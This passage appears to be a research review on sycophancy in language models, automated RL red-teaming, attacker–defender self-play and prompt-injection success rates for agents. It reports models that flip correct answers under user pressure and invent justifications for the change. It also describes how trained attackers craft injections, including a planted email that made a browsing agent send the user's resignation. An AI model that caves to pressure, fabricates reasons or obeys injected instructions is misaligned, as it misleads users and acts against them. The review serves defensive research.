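Results are less encouraging for models that handle images as well as text. *Benchmarking Gaslighting Negation Attacks Against Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models often reversed correct answers when a user flatly denied them, then made up reasons for the change. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found that the length of a model's reasoning did not reliably predict whether its answer was sycophantic.

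Reasoning may help when it gives the model something to check, which would explain most of these results. For example, a model can add 5 and 9 again, or look back at who gave an instruction. A disguised harmful request contains no error to find, and a longer chain of thought gives the model more chances to find a justification for helping. Matters of opinion also offer less to check. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that models were easier to persuade on subjective issues, while thinking made them more likely to keep correct answers to objective questions. This explanation is tentative because no study has varied the attack, the amount of reasoning and the training together.

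### When a model resists too much

A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on most tests of sycophancy, but it would be useless to a user who had spotted a real mistake. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training might teach a model to ignore too much. Their sycophancy test could not detect this because the user's suggestion was always wrong.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models multiple-choice questions along with a suggestion that contradicted the model's own answer. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so Opus 5 is much less sycophantic by the usual measure. But when the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook or an expert, Opus 5 still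 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

Opus 5 may simply have been more confident in its original answers. To rule out such differences between models, the researchers also compared each model with itself, with and without a system prompt that discouraged deference to the user and didn't mention other sources. With the prompt, the models deferred to the user less, but they also followed reliable sources less often, and the two declines were closely correlated.

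Sycophancy and openness to correction also share parts of the network. When the researchers set to zero a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, the models kept most of their other abilities but became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources.

They also told models that only a private grader would see the answer, and the user's claim influenced the answer about as much as before. Even if rewards for approval helped create this habit, it seems to persist when models are told the user won't see the answer. Training that only reduces approval-seeking could therefore leave much of the problem in place.

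Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less responsive to good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to teach four small open models to keep correct answers when a user objected without giving a reason. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of abandoning correct answers fell by 33 percentage points, but its rate of correcting wrong answers after seeing good evidence also fell, by about 50 points. On a dataset about obscure people and things, the same method improved both rates, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

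Training both skills together helped but did not fully solve the problem. Llama-3.1-8B improved on both measures in three of four datasets. Qwen3-8B, which rarely gave in before training, improved on both in only one. Training Qwen only to resist pressure had made it give in more often on all four datasets. These experiments used DPO, with SFT as a check, so they don't show whether RL would do better. A reward could cover both skills, for example by rewarding the model for keeping a correct total after a bare objection and for changing a wrong one after the user points out the error.

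A model can give in to pressure or ignore evidence, and measuring these failures separately requires questions where they lead to different answers. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) does this by combining pressure with new information. Suppose a model believes a shop closes at five, the user insists on six without giving a reason, and a notice in the prompt lists the closing time as seven. Answering six would mean the model gave in to pressure, and answering five would mean it ignored the evidence. A test that only recorded whether the model resisted the user would count five as a success.

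## What happens when the attacker is trained with rewards too?

Training a model to resist manipulation requires manipulative prompts. People can write them, but *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that the slowness of this work limited the range and variety of early attacks. Developers therefore also use automated red-teaming, in which one language model, the attacker, learns to write prompts that make another model, the target, misbehave. The attacker goes through ordinary reward training, but it earns its reward when the target misbehaves.

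### Why attackers repeat themselves

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attacker trained with rewards. The attacker wrote a prompt, the target answered it, and a classifier scored the answer to set the attacker's reward. The attacker needed no access to the target's weights. A KL penalty, like the one in ordinary RLHF, kept the attacker's prompts close to natural language.

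Attackers trained this way often wrote nearly the same prompt every time, as *DiveR-CT* points out. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) normally rewarded its attackers partly for variety, but removed that part of the reward in two experiments. One attacker was trained to elicit toxic text from GPT-2-xl, and the other to elicit false statements from a version of GPT-3. Both ended up writing a very narrow set of prompts. One sample from the GPT-2-xl experiment contained only the words "would" and "you", repeated several times.

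The reweighting formula helps explain the collapse. Suppose an attacker uses two attacks equally often, one of which succeeds 90% of the time and the other 80%. Training multiplies the odds in favour of the better attack by e^(β × 0.1). At β = 5, the better attack's share rises only to 62%, but at β = 50 it exceeds 99%. Chance adds to the effect, because an attacker that happens to succeed early with one attack may never try others that would have worked just as well.

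The attacker loses nothing by repeating an attack, because it earns the full reward each time, but the developer learns about only one weakness from all the copies.

### Rewards for new attacks

One remedy is to reduce the attacker's reward for repetition. Suppose a successful attack receives a reward of 1, and the developer subtracts up to 1 depending on how closely the attack resembles earlier ones. An exact copy of an attack that always works then receives 0, while a completely new attack that works half the time receives 0.5 on average.

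When a developer rewards an attacker for variety, the result depends on what each attack is compared with. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* rewarded differences within a batch of prompts, which still allows an attacker to repeat the same varied batch. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, instead rewarded attacks that differed from the attacker's past attempts.

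Beutel and colleagues also separated choosing a goal from trying to reach it. A language model first generated many different goals, each with its own instructions and scoring method, and the attacker then learned to achieve them. Scoring each goal separately should make it harder to earn a reward for text that is new but pointless. The researchers used the method for both prompt injections and prompts that draw out unsafe answers, and they report that the attacks were highly effective and considerably more varied than those from earlier general methods.

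Another approach, quality-diversity search, keeps the best attack found in each of many categories instead of only the best overall. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reviews such methods and recommends tracking the diversity of attacks alongside their success rate. A rising success rate could mean that the attacker has learned something new, or that it now uses only one attack. Diversity is difficult to measure because a simple comparison of wording may count a paraphrase as a new attack.

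### The loop of finding attacks and training against them

A developer can train the target on the attacker's successful attacks, run the attacker against the retrained target, and repeat. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this loop for Atlas, a web browser in which an agent can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf.

OpenAI's attacker is a language model trained with RL to write prompt injections. Before settling on one, it can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browsing agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can then revise the draft and test it again, several times if needed. This helps because hijacking an agent may take dozens of steps, and a reward given only at the end provides little information about what went wrong. The attacker also has an advantage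 over outsiders because it sees reasoning that OpenAI hides from users.

In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, concentrating on attacks that still succeed. By December 2025 it had released one such version to all Atlas users. It also uses records of the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model, and plans to add techniques it sees real attackers use to this process. However, OpenAI published no attack success rates from before and after the new training, so it's unclear how much the training helped.

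Anthropic trains Claude in a similar way. In November 2025, it described an RL method that places prompt injections in simulated web pages and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to comply. It also wrote that human security researchers consistently did better than automated systems at discovering creative attacks. A month later, OpenAI reported that its automated attacker had found strategies that didn't appear in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. These reports are compatible, since an automated attacker may miss many of the attacks that people find and still discover some new ones.

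The loop directly corrects only the weaknesses the attacker finds. If the attacker keeps producing the same few prompts, the target may learn to resist those and little else, much as adversarial training can leave a planted backdoor in place. Training on new attacks could also weaken resistance to old ones, so it makes sense to keep old attacks in the training data. To check whether the target has really improved, developers should test it with an attacker that wasn't used in training. OpenAI expects to continue this work for years and says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

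### Training attacker and defender together

In the basic loop, the attacker learns against a version of the target that the developer is about to replace. Self-play trains attacker and defender at the same time, so each has to keep adapting to the other. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a single model plays both roles, and a reward model judges the results.

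One reason to use a single model for both roles is that two separate models would need about twice the memory. The paper also argues that an attacker that starts from the same weights as the defender can expose the model's own weaknesses, whereas a defender trained against an outside attacker may adapt too closely to that attacker's methods. But a model that plays both roles can't practise defending against a technique it can't generate, and an outside attacker may use that technique. Since both roles use the same weights, training the model to attack could also affect how it behaves in ordinary use.

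In the simplest game of this kind, the attacker gets a reward of +1 and the defender gets -1 when the judge rates an answer unsafe, and the rewards are reversed when it rates the answer safe. In practice, the defender also needs a reward for helping with harmless requests, because otherwise it could win every round by refusing everything.

In theory, if the simple game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives every prompt an answer that the judge considers safe, provided that some possible defender could do so. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The current defender must therefore do as well against the current attacker as the always-safe defender would, which means the attacker never succeeds. Since the attacker can't gain by switching either, no other prompt would succeed.

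This proof describes the equilibrium but doesn't show that training will reach it. The players could cycle, with the defender losing its resistance to old attacks as it learns to stop new ones. Training can also stall in a way that looks like an equilibrium. Under GRPO, the attacker learns nothing from a group of attacks that all fail, even if an attack it has never tried would succeed.

The guarantee also depends on the judge's accuracy, because the defender can give harmful answers at equilibrium if the judge labels them safe. The guarantee covers only the kinds of input included in the game, so a defender trained only on chat messages has no guarantee against instructions hidden in a web page.

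### How a 1% success rate becomes 63%

An attacker who fails can usually try again. By the formula for repeated tries, if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent. If an attack always worked in one scenario out of 100 and never worked in the others, the average success rate would also be 1%, but the attacker would break only 1% of scenarios no matter how many times it tried.

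Measured results fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The measured rate at 100 attempts is lower because some scenarios were much harder to break than others, but it is still more than 13 times the single-attempt rate.

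### What the developers' figures show

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that prompt injections against its first browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without added safety measures and 11.2% with them. Willison (2025) called the lower figure "still a catastrophic failure rate".

Three months later, Anthropic tested newer models against an attacker that tried and combined known techniques, making 100 attempts in each environment. Against Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded with no outside safeguards, 7.6% with the original ones and 1.4% with improved ones. For the older Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. The improved safeguards, which scan incoming content for hidden instructions, made a larger difference than the choice of model.

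Results also depend on what the agent is doing. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 in one coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and a later Anthropic test of the same kind used 14 scenarios, so each scenario may have counted for about seven percentage points.

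Anthropic published more detailed results in September 2026 in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a document that reports a model's test results at release. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting:

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Opus 5, safeguards off | Opus 5, safeguards on | Fable 5.1, safeguards off | Fable 5.1, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
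| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Browser use | 10 | 2.1% | 0% | 2.6% | 0% |

The safeguards in the first three rows are probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. No attack succeeded against either model in 110 browser scenarios, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% of scenarios.

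Even with "safeguards off", other classifiers that block risky requests about cybersecurity or biology stayed on for these models. When one of them blocked a request to Fable 5.1, an older model usually answered instead, most often Opus 4.8. This happened with about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger coding attacker. Every successful attack counted against Fable 5.1 came from an older model's answer, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. This is encouraging, but the classifiers had let those requests through, so the requests may have contained different or weaker attacks.

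Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, says that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported. It also says that in some cases Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

Comparisons between companies are less certain. On an updated Gray Swan benchmark, attackers given up to 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most others fell between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published these figures, and the models ran under different conditions. The Claude models had their usual blocking classifiers but no safeguards specific to prompt injection, while Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the others through their public services, which may have had extra protection.

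### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates safety

A test with a fixed list of attacks measures their average success rate. A real attacker can choose which attack to use, so the relevant number is the success rate of the best one they can find. If a model resists 999 of 1,000 known attacks but always fails against the last, the average success rate is 0.1%, yet an attacker who finds that attack can succeed every time. Developers can also train their models on known attacks, which lowers the average without necessarily stopping new ones.

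Opus 5's good scores on browser attacks were quickly outdated. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* also reports no successful attacks against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5 on the company's original browser test, even without the probes and classifiers. But on the newer browser test in the September system card, also without those safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 7 of 110 scenarios and against Fable 5 in 18.

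Gray Swan's benchmark changed in a similar way. In July, the figure for Opus 5 was 2.0% after 15 attempts. The September version added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the figure rose to 4.8%, although some test conditions also changed.

Even the newer browser test isn't fully adaptive. Anthropic developed the attacks by testing them on an older model, Opus 4.7, and then used them on the newer ones. An adaptive attacker adjusts to the model it is attacking, as a person would, so its success rate better measures what a determined opponent could do.

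The results of an adaptive test depend on how strong the attacker is. For the coding test, Gray Swan used Shade, an attacker that combines search, RL and ideas from people. It trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then used it to attack newer Claude models in the same scenarios. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer, on a more varied set of attacks. Without the probes, the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 rose from 2.7% to 90.9%, with the same model and scenarios.

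The models' ranking also changed. Opus 5 did better than both Fable models against the older attacker, but it did worst of the four models tested against the stronger one. Sonnet 5 remained the most resistant without probes, though its attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 19.5%. Testing with a weak attacker can therefore mislead customers about both how safe each model is and which is safer.

Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a useful stress test, not a forecast of real attacks. Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, and it had 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the victim has set up the agent, and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection.

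That is a fair reason not to read 90.9% as the risk to an ordinary user. But an attacker can practise on their own account with a public product and send the same malicious email to thousands of people, as Anthropic points out. Testing a trained attacker on scenarios it has never seen would help show how much of its success depends on knowing the test in advance.
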